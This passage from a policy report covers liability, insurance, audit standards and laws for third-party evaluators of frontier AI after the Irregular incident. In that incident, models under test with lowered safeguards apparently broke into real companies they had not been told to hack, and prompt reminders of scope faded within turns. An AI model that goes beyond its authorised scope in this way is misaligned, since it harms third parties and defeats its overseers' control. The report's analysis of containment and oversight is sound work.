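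Florida's attorney general has also sued to bar OpenAI from developing new models without safeguards approved by a third party, citing the Hugging Face breach and other hacks by OpenAI's agents, according to The National Law Review's *OpenAI Sued for AI Agent Hacks* (2026). California's attorney general has subpoenaed OpenAI in an investigation that began after the Hugging Face breach, according to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. Eight other attorneys general sued the company on 14 October under consumer-protection laws, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*, but that case is about whether OpenAI misled users about its chatbot's safety.

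The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, is running the investigation most likely to cover Irregular's tests. On 14 October it sent Anthropic and OpenAI demands, each more than 50 pages long, for documents about security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy, as Curi reports in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (2026). The FTC confirmed issuing the subpoenas, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*.

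PYMNTS's *FTC Subpoenas AI Companies Over Security Breaches Amid Shifting White House Policy* describes the incidents as ones in which agents entered corporate and government systems without authorisation. The break-ins by both companies' agents during Irregular's tests fit that description, so the demands probably cover them. But the press reports do not name Irregular as a target or mention subpoenas to Google or Meta. Zweifel-Keegan reports that the investigation also includes METR. The FTC plans to send demands to other AI organisations later, and Irregular would be an obvious candidate.

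The FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, rejects the idea that agents "break loose" with wills of their own and compares them to tools that do what someone tells them, according to The Straits Times' *US trade commission chair suggests AI developers should be liable*. The comparison only partly fits Irregular's tests, where people told the models to hack a target, but the models broke into companies they had not been told to hack. The FTC would also have to prove an unfair or deceptive practice, and Ferguson has argued that unfairness requires a substantial injury that people could not avoid. A successful FTC case might not compensate the breached companies, but it could uncover the network records and messages that a private claimant would need.

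### How contracts and insurance divide the cost

An indemnity is a promise to cover another party's losses, such as the cost of an outsider's claim. A liability cap limits what the parties can claim from each other. If a court finds a developer and an evaluator equally at fault for a victim's $10 million loss, and both can pay, the final split between them depends on their contract.

| Contract between the companies | Developer pays | Evaluator pays | Victim receives |
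|---|---|---|---|
| No indemnity or cap | $5 million | $5 million | $10 million |
| Evaluator gives a full indemnity | $0 | $10 million | $10 million |
| Evaluator's indemnity and all its liability to the developer capped at $2 million | $8 million | $2 million | $10 million |
| Developer gives a full indemnity | $10 million | $0 | $10 million |

The last column does not change because the victim never signed the contract. Two companies cannot contract away a stranger's right to sue in tort, the area of law that includes negligence, or reduce it. In the third row, if the victim claims the full $10 million from the evaluator, the evaluator has to pay it and then recover $8 million from the developer.

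The indemnity terms still matter to a victim if one of the companies cannot pay. A large developer's indemnity may let a small evaluator settle a claim it could not otherwise afford. An evaluator with only $50 million could not pay most of a $500 million loss, even if it had promised the developer to cover it.

Similarly, a liability insurer pays up to the policy's limit, and the evaluator owes the rest. The insurer may refuse to pay if the policy excludes deliberate acts or this type of AI test. If the victim has its own cyber insurance, that insurer may pay first and then sue the evaluator or developer to get its money back. No indemnity, cap or insurance policy for Irregular's tests is public.

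### When a firm cannot pay for the harm it causes

The economist Steven Shavell analysed the effect of limited assets in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). A firm is judgment-proof if it cannot pay in full for the harm it causes. Its victims may go uncompensated, and the firm has less reason to prevent the harm.

Suppose an evaluator has assets of $50 million and a 1% chance of causing a $500 million loss. A precaution costing $2 million would cut the chance to 0.1%. These figures are illustrative and do not describe Irregular.

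| | Without the precaution | With the precaution | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss to society | $5 million | $0.5 million | $4.5 million |
| Expected loss to the firm | $0.5 million | $0.05 million | $0.45 million |

The precaution would bring society a net benefit of $2.5 million. But the firm can lose no more than its $50 million, so spending $2 million on the precaution would save it only $0.45 million in expected losses. The precaution would make financial sense for the firm only if it had at least $222 million to lose ($2 million divided by the 0.9-percentage-point reduction in risk).

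Investors valued Irregular at $450 million in 2025, according to StartupCafe's *Un startup din Israel, în centrul incidentelor de securitate cibernetică*. A victim might collect far less than that, because the firm's value could collapse after a serious accident. But the owners would bear that loss, so they have a reason to be careful. If the owners in the example had a $450 million business at stake, the precaution would save them an expected $4.05 million, and they would pay for it.

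The judgment-proof problem also does not explain why Irregular left its network open. If a $10,000 connection test reduced the risk as much as the $2 million precaution, even the firm with $50 million would save 45 times what it spent. Limited assets better explain why a firm would not pay for a second network barrier or round-the-clock monitoring.

### Making someone pay

Lawmakers could make developers liable for accidents in tests that their contractors run. A developer that could pay the full $500 million would save an expected $4.5 million by funding the $2 million precaution. Developers also decide whether to lower a model's safeguards and can demand an inspection before handing the model over.

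If four developers share an evaluator and each bears a quarter of the risk, the precaution saves each about $1.1 million, which is too little for any of them to buy it alone. They would all gain if the evaluator took the precaution and added $0.5 million to each client's fees. The rule should apply equally to developers' internal tests, because otherwise they could reduce their liability by dropping outside evaluators and doing more testing themselves.

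Compulsory insurance would put an insurer's money at stake as well as the evaluator's. In the example, the evaluator would need about $172 million of cover on top of its own $50 million for the precaution to pay for itself, and the insurer would have to lower the premium to reflect the reduced risk. At first, insurers would probably charge careful and careless evaluators the same, because they have too few past claims to tell them apart.

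A minimum capital requirement does not depend on an insurer's judgment, but it would be much harder on small firms. The evaluator in the example would need $222 million in assets to have a reason to take the precaution, and $500 million to compensate the victims fully. Accenture could hold that much, but most specialist evaluators probably could not.

The main argument against heavy liability for evaluators is that it could drive out careful small firms along with careless ones, in a market that already has too few, and leave developers to check their own models. Developer liability avoids much of this harm to the market because it puts the largest risks on the companies best able to pay. Evaluators could still carry modest compulsory insurance for ordinary claims. Victims would then have a realistic chance of compensation without every evaluator needing the finances of a large company.

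### Legal protection for good-faith testing

Many researchers want evaluators to have more legal protection. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024) reports that many workshop speakers supported "safe harbors", rules that protect testers from legal action if they meet certain conditions. Deb Raji, a researcher who has audited AI systems, said that auditors lacked protection against retaliation. Harley Geiger of the Hacking Policy Council said that existing protections for security research should expand to cover tests for problems such as bias and harmful output.

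Software security provides a partial model. The US Department of Justice has a policy against prosecuting good-faith security research under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, but private companies can still sue. The UK's Computer Misuse Act, as originally passed, had no specific defence for such research. Without clear protection, a cautious researcher may avoid a useful test because even a weak legal threat is expensive to answer.

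These proposals mainly concern researchers who deliberately test a system for flaws. By contrast, a company that a model attacks by accident gets no benefit from the test and had no chance to refuse it. A safe harbor could protect a careful evaluator from prosecution and from claims by the developer while leaving that company's right to compensation intact.

An evaluator should have to earn that protection by proving that it checked the network before the run, monitored the model and was able to stop it. Good intentions are too weak a condition, since nobody at Irregular appears to have wanted a model to attack a real company. Courts and insurers could use the same evidence to judge whether an evaluator had taken reasonable care, but they would need an agreed standard.

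## What standards could require of evaluators

Evaluators do not yet have an agreed standard for running hacking tests on AI models. Government agencies, evaluators and researchers have published voluntary standards since late 2025, but these cover different things, and few deal with the kind of fault that Irregular had.

### Three separate qualities

A standard for evaluators can cover their independence and competence, the quality of their tests and reports, or the security of their test environments. A secure environment has to keep intruders out and stop the model from reaching anyone outside.

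An evaluator can do well on one of these and badly on another. UK AISI takes no fees from developers and has highly skilled staff, but nobody was watching its July test as it ran. Irregular's tests clearly distinguished GPT-6 Astra from its predecessor, but some of its environments had an open route to the internet. Conversely, a perfectly sealed environment doesn't make the results valid if the model has already seen the test questions in training.

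A general label such as "certified evaluator" would therefore mislead buyers unless it stated which of the three qualities someone had checked.

### What counts as an audit

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) contains the most detailed proposal so far. Brundage runs AVERI, and his co-authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which could carry out the recommended audits. Not every author endorses every claim in the paper.

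Under one definition of an audit, the auditor verifies the developer's claims, such as how much computing power it used to train a model, and evaluates the developer's systems and practices against relevant standards. Both activities require access to non-public information.

The paper sets out eight principles:

- Cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, poor information security, and social harms such as emotional dependence on AI.
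- Examine the whole company, not just one model.
- State how much confidence the audit supports.
- Give auditors deep access, with protection for the developer's secrets.
- Keep the conclusions current, and withdraw them when the conditions behind them change.
- Use independent experts.
- Follow a consistent process, but let auditors choose their methods.
- Report the scope, reasoning and conclusions clearly.

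The principle about the whole company is the most relevant to Irregular's tests. Brundage and colleagues warn of "abstraction errors", in which an auditor is right about the part it examined but wrong about the company as a whole. The auditor may check the flagship product and miss a riskier internal model, or approve settings that the company later changes. A company with a well-protected public product may also have poorly protected training systems.

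Another version of this error is to assume that test conditions are safe together because each is safe alone. Irregular's tests combined lowered safeguards with an internet connection, which may each be acceptable separately.

### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues grade audits by AI Assurance Level (AAL). Audits at higher levels require more access and time, and rely less on the developer's word. They describe their cost estimates as very uncertain.

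| Level | Duration | Access | What the audit can detect | Cost | When feasible, as estimated in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, with safety filters on or off; some internal documents; key staff | Obvious failures in that system | $300,000–$600,000 | Already |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Some of the models' internals; samples of logs; safety documents; past incidents; staff from several departments | Negligence, selective reporting, and gaps between policy and practice in the areas sampled | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
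| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models and training data; continuous monitoring; authority to examine anything | Most concealment, including large undisclosed training runs | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks and surprise inspections by several independent teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

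If a developer claimed that its outside evaluators run their hacking tests offline, an AAL-1 auditor would read the policy, interview a few people and largely accept what they said. An AAL-2 auditor would want direct evidence from a sample of test environments. If one in 20 of a large number of environments had an open route to the internet, an auditor who checked 20 at random would have about a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of finding at least one. At AAL-3, continuous monitoring could raise an alarm soon after such a route appeared. AAL-4 would also protect against faked logs, though nobody has accused Irregular of faking anything.

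The auditor could do this only if it had access to the evaluator's machines. An audit of Anthropic's systems alone might have found that the company relied on Irregular's word, but not that the network was open.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for every frontier developer and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers, such as those whose systems were within three months of the state of the art at some point in the past year.

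### Where outside testing falls on the scale

When the paper came out, AAL-1 was the highest level anyone had achieved. Most evaluators had no more access than ordinary users, and few looked at how a developer manages risk. Brundage and colleagues count METR's 2025 review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report among the first AAL-1 audits.

Most of the testing described in system cards falls below that level, because it measures models without checking the developer's claims. It is also much shorter. Irregular and Apollo had days, while an AAL-1 audit typically takes a few weeks.

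METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic comes closer to AAL-2 in its length and access, but it did not cover the company's safety practices as a whole. The scale measures only how confident the auditor can be, and readers who cannot see the redacted evidence may have good reason to be less confident. The paper proposes arbitration for disputes over redactions and a public summary that the auditor confirms is fair.

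A high assurance level is also weak evidence of how safely the auditor runs its own tests. The paper discusses secure test environments mainly as a way to prevent leaks and to stop the developer from watching or influencing the tests. An auditor could protect all of the developer's secrets and still let a model attack a third party during a test.

### How to keep auditors independent and competent

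Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from directly owning shares in a company they audit, while other team members would have to disclose theirs. They also want waiting periods when people move between developers and auditors. Because experts are scarce, someone who recently left a developer could still do narrow technical work under an independent lead.

Auditors should not depend heavily on one client's fees. Other professions often limit each client's share to 10% or 15% of annual revenue. An evaluator with four equal clients gets 25% from each, and it would need at least seven to get below 15%. That many frontier developers may not be willing to buy the same test, so the paper suggests that AI may need a higher limit. Evaluators could also find other kinds of clients, though this might distract a small firm from its specialty.

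The paper is stricter about the highest levels of assurance, requiring that an AAL-3 auditor be paid by a source other than the company it audits. It called for progress towards alternative payment models by the end of 2026, but the pooled fund and the assignment of evaluators by an outside body still appear to be only proposals.

The paper proposes an accreditation programme to check competence, with a basic tier covering AI systems, audit methods and ethics, and specialist qualifications in fields such as cybersecurity and biosecurity. It would make sense for the programme to cover running dangerous tests safely as well, because someone skilled at attacking networks may still be careless about containing a model.

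A non-profit oversight body would set standards, inspect auditors, fine them and withdraw accreditation. It could also pay a second auditor to repeat an audit with the same access and see whether the two audits agreed. To limit the industry's influence, much of the body's board would come from outside both AI companies and audit firms, and several governments could appoint members.

Clients would benefit from such a body too. Shea Brown, who runs the AI assurance firm BABL AI, says in Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* that clients "can't really tell who's legitimate". Accreditation is the first piece of infrastructure he would build.

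### What the voluntary documents cover

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of outside evaluators, wrote AEF-1, which Brundage and colleagues describe as the first set of standards for evaluating frontier AI. By their account, it does not allow payment to depend on the results. It requires disclosure of conflicts of interest, including financial dependence, and protects the evaluator's freedom to choose its methods. Reports should identify the evaluator and state the scope, the limits on access and any restrictions on publication. The Forum recommends using the standard as a baseline for contracts.

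AEF-1 would help with several of the problems described earlier, such as developers not naming their evaluators and evaluators not being allowed to publish their findings, but none of its terms would close an open network.

*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, covers the quality of tests. Government institutes from nine countries and the EU completed it in July 2026 for evaluators who use existing tests that software can mark, such as multiple-choice questions. It recommends that evaluators decide why they are testing and define exactly what they want to measure before choosing a test. They should then check whether the test measures that ability, whether it is hard enough to distinguish the best models, and whether models may have trained on the questions.

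The document also advises evaluators to compare automatic marking with human judgement on a representative sample. Evaluators who adjust prompts to get a model's best performance should record each change, the reason for it and its effect on the results. These steps would help prevent misleading results, which a shared evaluator can give to several developers at once.

However, the document leaves out agentic tests, such as Irregular's long hacking simulations. It lists sandbox configuration among the extra issues those tests raise and refers evaluators to other guidance. An evaluator could therefore follow every recommendation without learning how to contain a model during a hacking test. AISI says the network will pay particular attention to agentic capabilities in its next best-practice work.

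### Keeping intruders out and the model in

Anyone who steals an evaluator's login may get access to an unreleased model. RUSI (2026), a British defence think tank, has produced a matrix of the risks of different kinds of access. Even low-level access can help an attacker map a system, according to Compare the Cloud's *RUSI report finds AI safety evaluations riddled with security gaps*. Permission to change a model's internals is especially dangerous because an attacker could corrupt the model without setting off an alarm. There is also no standard procedure for withdrawing access, according to the article, so some evaluators may keep it when they no longer need it.

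Those controls protect the developer. On 12 November 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate, a government intelligence and cybersecurity agency, published guidance that also addresses the danger to everyone else. *Securing AI testing environments* applies to cyber tests in which a model can run code or use tools, credentials or networks, and to tests with lowered safeguards. It tells organisations to:

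- work out in advance how an agent might misuse its tools, permissions or network access
- limit its permissions and give it credentials that expire quickly
- test the emergency shutdown, and make sure that operators can isolate the system
- fix weaknesses and learn from earlier incidents

The guidance also warns against relying only on prompts or a model's own safeguards. Anthropic's replays support this, since a reminder of the scope worked much less well three turns later. The guidance is mainly for senior leaders who authorise tests, so it is as relevant to a developer's head of security as to an evaluator's engineers.

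*Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes what UK AISI changed after its own incident. UK AISI tightened control of internet access, introduced monitoring during tests, and reconsidered the design of both the tests and their environments. Several of its teams worked on this with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. The first phase took about nine weeks, from 28 July, when UK AISI stopped the tests, to around 1 October, when it was ready to resume most evaluation work.

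UK AISI deliberately allowed internet access to make its test realistic. A rule that every test must be offline would have prevented its incident, but would also have sacrificed that realism. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, called the experiment "good science and reasonable practice", according to Scientific American. Ciaran Martin, who founded the National Cyber Security Centre, told the magazine that the year's incidents shared a lack of monitoring. A standard could therefore require live monitoring for every high-risk hacking test and set separate conditions for tests that need the internet.

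The Australian document is advice, like the US agencies' October guidance. UK AISI does not want to impose requirements on developers either. *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) sets out AISI's plan to develop good practice with industry, which could later inform formal standards. Irregular's white paper would be a natural contribution to that work if it appears.

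### What laboratory accreditation adds

Laboratories that test drinking water or building materials have an international standard, ISO/IEC 17025. An accreditation body, such as UKAS in Britain, sends experts to examine a laboratory's methods, equipment and records and to watch its staff at work. It then accredits the laboratory for particular tests. An AI evaluator could similarly earn accreditation for biology questions but not for hacking tests.

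ISO/IEC 17025 also calls for laboratories to compare their results with those of other laboratories where possible. In a proficiency test, an organiser sends the same sample to several laboratories and checks which ones get the wrong answer. Evaluators could similarly all test the same model, and a large disagreement between their results would reveal a problem with at least one evaluator's method. To check containment, an inspector could add a hidden but harmless escape route to a copy of the test environment and see whether the evaluator's checks found it.

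The part most useful for the Irregular case covers work that turns out to be faulty. The laboratory must consider whether to stop work, assess the effect on its earlier results, and notify customers where necessary. This closely resembles the infrastructure-scoped notice and retrospective mapping that SC Media recommends for AI testing contracts. Ordinary laboratories have worked under similar rules for years, so the idea is less radical than it may seem to evaluators.

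ISO/IEC 17025 is meant to make laboratory results reliable, not to protect people nearby. The 2005 edition explicitly excluded safety requirements for running a laboratory. A version for AI evaluators would need to add a section on containment.

### What financial auditing adds

After the Enron scandal, the US Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). Brundage and colleagues model their proposed oversight body on the PCAOB. The Act and similar European rules provide four tools that the voluntary AI documents lack or only outline.

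**Inspection.** The Act requires inspections every year for firms that audit more than 100 public companies, and at least every three years for smaller ones. Inspectors choose individual audits and review the evidence. In 2023 they found serious deficiencies in 46% of the audits they reviewed, though they pick many of the audits because they are riskier.

Irregular's network was open for at least six months. An inspector who visited once that year, on a random day, would have had about a 50% chance of arriving while it was open. With one visit every three years, the chance would have been about 17%. To detect the problem, the inspector would also have had to choose an affected environment and try to connect to the internet from it, since the paperwork presumably described it as offline.

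Firms can cheat if they know what the inspectors will examine. In 2019 KPMG paid $50 million to settle charges by the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Some of its staff had obtained confidential lists of the audits that the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board planned to inspect, and had revised their work on those audits. An inspector of evaluators should therefore choose which environment to examine on the day of the inspection.

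**Limits on other services.** US auditors may not keep a client's books, design its financial computer systems or run its internal audit, because they might end up checking their own work. Irregular could reasonably test models for some clients and recommend safeguards to others, but it should not be the only judge of safeguards it recommended. A complete ban on advice would be hard on small evaluators that need the income.

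There are so few evaluators that switching between them is difficult. US audit rules let a client keep the same firm but require a new lead partner after five years. An evaluator could likewise rotate the engineer who approves the network. Rotation every five years would be far too slow to catch a fault that lasted about six months, so a second engineer should also check every high-risk test.

**Sanctions.** The PCAOB can fine auditors, ban individuals and cancel a firm's registration. In 2023 Germany's audit regulator barred EY from taking on new public-interest clients, such as listed companies, for two years for its failures at Wirecard, a payments company that collapsed in a fraud scandal. If only one evaluator can run a particular test at short notice, banning it also harms its clients. It would be better to suspend the evaluator's high-risk tests until it passes a new inspection and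 let it continue its other work.

### How the requirements would have worked at Irregular

The effects below are estimates based on the companies' published accounts.

| Requirement | Where it comes from | Probable effect |
|---|---|---|
| Check every route to the internet before each run | Anthropic's list for outside testers | Prevented most or all of the break-ins |
| Tighter control of internet access | AISI | Prevented most or all, if a separate barrier enforced it |
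| Live monitoring that can stop a run | Anthropic's list; AISI has added live monitoring | Detected the fault by January; shortened or prevented the break-ins |
| Credentials that expire quickly | *Securing AI testing environments* | Possibly blocked Mythos 5's route; little effect on the others |
| Tested emergency shutdown | *Securing AI testing environments* | Shortened a break-in once someone had noticed it |
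| Yearly surprise inspection with a connection test | Adapted from financial auditing | At best an even chance of detecting the fault |
| Review of earlier work after a fault | ISO/IEC 17025 | Possibly revealed the January break-in before September |
| AAL-2 audit of the developer | Brundage and colleagues | Possibly detected the reliance on a single layer of defence |
| Limits on shares and dependence on one client | Brundage and colleagues | Little or none |
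| Good practice for automated tests | International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science | Little or none |

A check of only the machine on which the model started would have found Opus 4.7's direct connection, but it could have missed the routes that Anthropic's other models took. The first requirement should therefore specify that evaluators must also test the target machines and try any credentials within the model's reach.

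Independence rules would have done little to prevent Irregular's mistake, which was technical. They would be more useful after an incident, when an evaluator has to decide how much to tell the public about its clients' models.

### Whether it is too early for standards

The Semafor opinion column *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* defends the US government's decision not to publish its framework for assessing frontier models. It argues that there is not yet much to hide, and compares AI to the aeroplanes of the 1920s, which became safe only after decades of research and regulation. Few people expect that anyone can truly certify an AI model as safe.

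The history of aviation also supports starting early. Brundage and colleagues note that the United States introduced some certification in 1926, with support from industry leaders who thought aviation could not reach its commercial potential without federal action on safety. The government tightened the rules considerably after serious accidents, including a 1956 crash over the Grand Canyon. The first rules were useful long before anyone knew how to make flying as safe as it is now.

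The objection is strongest against fixed pass marks for models. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, told Fathom that she always has to work with the client to define what "good" means. A standard that set that definition now could lock in a poor test. But developers also complain about the lack of common methods. OpenAI and Anthropic have objected that the UK and US institutes test models differently, according to Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute*.

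Standards for securing the test environment could come first, while those for test quality stay flexible. Blocking a network connection, limiting a login or testing a shutdown switch doesn't require a mature science of AI.

### Box-ticking

Brundage and colleagues worry that companies will aim to satisfy a checklist instead of reducing the risk. Formal standards can also take years to update, while AI systems change within months. Brundage and colleagues suggest keeping the goals fixed but letting the methods change, with experts free to look beyond the checklist.

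Requiring evaluators to tick a box marked "offline" has the same weakness as a contractual promise of isolation, because an employee at Irregular could have ticked it honestly and still been wrong. Even if the standard requires the result of a connection test, an evaluator might try only the addresses listed on the form. Inspectors should therefore sometimes try routes that the standard does not mention.

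A certificate can also make buyers less careful. It might have made Anthropic even less likely to ask Irregular for proof. Certificates should therefore state what the inspector tested and when, and lapse if the evaluator makes a major change to its environment.

### Who can afford to comply

Much of the cost of accreditation is the same for small and large evaluators. If the paperwork takes two full-time employees, it uses about 4% of Irregular's staff, 20% of a ten-person firm's and a negligible share of Accenture's. Accreditation rules could therefore shrink a market that already has too few specialists. Fathom warns that if the assurance profession does not organise itself, the largest incumbents may be among those who define it.

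Brundage and colleagues propose that a lead auditor take responsibility for the whole audit and hire specialists for parts of it. This would let small evaluators take part without covering every subject, but large accounting and consulting firms may also benefit, by taking most of the lead roles and client relationships. Specialists should be able to earn accreditation in their own field and work directly for a developer when the developer needs only one kind of test.

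The requirements could also depend on the danger of the test rather than the size of the firm. An evaluator doesn't need a second network barrier or overnight monitoring to put multiple-choice questions to a public model, but it needs both to run an unreleased model with its cyber safeguards off, even if it has only ten employees. If the evaluator cannot afford them, the developer can pay for them or run the test in its own secure environment.

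## What laws and public commitments require of outside auditors

An evaluator has to follow a voluntary standard only if a law or contract requires it. Since mid-2025, Illinois, California and the EU have each adopted rules on who may check a frontier developer and on what terms. Most of the duties fall on developers. California also regulates auditors, but those rules probably don't apply to hacking tests like Irregular's.

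The table compares the three state laws with the EU's Code of Practice, which developers can choose to sign.

| | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 | California AB 1405 | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Audits from January 2028 | Criteria due by January 2028 | Registration compulsory from January 2029 | Enforcement of the underlying Act since August 2026 |
| Who must be audited | Developers with over $500 million in revenue and a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Nobody | Nobody | Signatories must have their most capable models evaluated, with two exceptions |
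| Who may audit | A third party with proven competence and experience of employing or hiring frontier-safety experts | Anyone; the state designates those with proven expertise | Only registered auditors, if the audit covers controls needed to comply with state law | Qualified independent evaluators |
| Independence | Neither side has a financial interest in the other; pay does not depend on the result | No operational or management dependence; pay at market rates that does not depend on the result | No interest likely to impair judgement; no auditing of one's own work; a 12-month gap for the client's former staff | Required; detailed definition not found |
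| What the auditor reports, and to whom | Compliance, deviations and internal controls, to the developer, which publishes a redacted copy and sends it to the state | Its own methods and changes in its funding and governance, to the state each year | Scope, results, deficiencies and limitations, to the client | Not found |
| Penalty | For the developer, up to $1 million, then up to $3 million per violation | For the auditor, suspension or loss of designation | For the auditor, removal from the registry and referral to the attorney general | For the developer, fines under the AI Act |
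| Duties on the evaluator itself | Professional standards, with no penalty for the auditor | Yes, if it seeks designation | Yes, if it conducts a covered audit | Expertise, security and confidentiality, enforced only through the developer |

### Illinois: an audit against the developer's own plan

Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. The law made Illinois the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026).

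The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires each large developer to publish a framework explaining how it manages catastrophic risks, and to follow it. Every year the developer must hire an outside auditor to check that it has done so. The auditor may see everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of published documents. To protect its secrets, the developer may insist that the auditor work on its premises and take no copies.

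The audit report must state whether the developer has "substantially complied", explain any material deviation, and list the methods, the information reviewed and any conflicts of interest. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It must also describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing that information. An evaluator working under an ordinary contract may have to negotiate for this much disclosure. In Illinois, the developer writes the explanation of the redactions, so readers may not learn whether the auditor thought they were justified.

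The law's main weakness is that the developer largely decides what the auditor will check. The Act lists ten topics for the framework but leaves most of the content to the company. Because a developer can be fined for breaking its own framework, it has a reason to keep its promises vague. If it promises to check every outside test network before each run, it risks a fine whenever someone forgets. Promising to "use appropriate outside testing" is much less risky.

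The fines are also small. A developer that skipped its first audit would pay at most $1 million, roughly the minimum that Brundage and colleagues expect a moderately deep audit to cost. Bad publicity would probably hurt the developer more than the fine. A developer that wants to save money is more likely to buy a shallow audit than to skip the audit.

Levi and colleagues see the law as part of an emerging patchwork of state rules, while DLA Piper (2026) expects the state laws to become a de facto national standard for transparency. Illinois will let a developer comply with an equivalent federal measure instead of its own law, but only if that measure also requires independent audits.

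### California: approved verifiers and a registry

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two bills on 9 September 2026 that CIO Dive describes as a framework for independent evaluation and audits. SB 813 lets auditors apply to become "independent verification organisations", and AB 1405 creates a public registry of AI auditors.

SB 813 does not require anyone to hire a verifier. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the state's Government Operations Agency until January 2028 to write the application rules and the criteria for designation. The agency must consider an applicant's technical staff, methods, conflicts of interest and independence. It must also write procedures for suspending verifiers, taking into account factors including conflicts of interest, poor documentation and "lapses in cybersecurity".

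Earlier versions offered developers a much bigger reward. California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025) describes the original bill as giving developers civil immunity for harm caused by a model that an approved private body had certified. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) describes a narrower protection in one early version, a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which an injured person could try to disprove. According to a California State Assembly analysis, a later version would have created a state commission to set minimum and advanced safety standards.

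Legislators dropped the legal protection and the commission. Under the final law, a court may consider an audit as evidence but may not treat it as conclusive. Developers therefore have much less reason to volunteer for an audit, but a company harmed by a certified model keeps its full right to sue.

AB 1405 is stricter with the auditors it applies to. From 2029, nobody may offer or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering. The definition in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) covers audits of the controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law.

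A registered auditor may not check work that it materially designed or operated for the client. An individual auditor may not look for a job with the client during the audit. The auditor must state what it failed to assess and what evidence it could not get, and must keep its records for ten years. It may not punish employees who report misconduct, whereas Illinois's whistleblower rules restrict only developers.

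AB 1405 will let Californians look up who audits AI companies, but the auditor gives its report to the client, and the law doesn't require either of them to publish it. Licensed accountants can follow their own profession's rules instead of most of AB 1405's requirements, and the state accountancy board investigates complaints against them.

### The EU: outside evaluation with two exceptions

Meta did not sign the Code of Practice, and companies may show in other ways that they comply with the AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). A company that breaks the Act can be fined up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, far more than Illinois can fine a large company.

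Signatories must have independent outsiders evaluate their models for systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale dangers from the most capable models. Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) summarises the two exceptions. One is for a model as safe as another that has already passed. To use it, a developer must compare the models' benchmark scores and features such as their architecture. Developers usually have that information only about their own models, according to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The exception will therefore mostly help companies that update a model outsiders have already tested.

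The other exception applies when a developer cannot find a qualified evaluator after reasonable efforts. This keeps a shortage of evaluators from blocking every release, but it also weakens the duty during one. Illinois has no such exception, so a developer there must find an auditor or risk a fine.

The *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) gives evaluators generous access, including to a model's chain of thought and the version with the fewest safeguards. This should make the tests more informative, but it also means that more outside firms will run very capable models with few safeguards. The Future of Life Institute's summary says that evaluators must follow strict security and confidentiality protocols, which seem intended to protect the developer's secrets. The summary does not mention keeping the model away from outsiders. The Code's safety chapter applies only to model providers, so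 an evaluator that ignored the protocols might lose a client but would not be fined under the Code.

### The White House accord and embedded evaluators

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It is voluntary, as Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes a one-page document with four layers of oversight:

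- internal controls that monitor models and prevent them from hacking or gaining unintended access to other systems
- an internal team that makes sure those controls work
- an independent external auditor or evaluator
- an independent board committee that oversees the rest

The accord covers the harm done in Irregular's tests better than any of the laws do, because it sets no minimum level of harm. Illinois's framework covers only catastrophic risks, with the same high thresholds as California's SB 53. A signatory whose model breaks into a small company's systems during a test has arguably failed to keep its commitment under the accord, but nobody can fine it for that.

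The third layer is vaguer. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the accord does not appoint a common auditor or specify a testing method, and the companies will meet regularly to develop standards. Each company can presumably choose its own auditor. Because the accord allows an "auditor or evaluator", a developer could appoint the firm that already runs its hacking tests. That firm might then have to judge controls that depend on its own network.

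Avani Desai, who runs the assessment firm Schellman, wrote a Fortune column about a "giant loophole" in the accord, under the line "Who audits the AI auditors?" (Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*). Her firm sells accredited AI assurance and would gain from a rule requiring accreditation, but her question is a good one because the accord has no procedure for checking the auditor.

On 4 October 2026, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal policy and report within 120 days on AI's risks and opportunities. If the 120 days began that day, the report is due around 1 February 2027. The Force could recommend firmer rules for auditors, but its stated purpose is to keep America ahead in AI.

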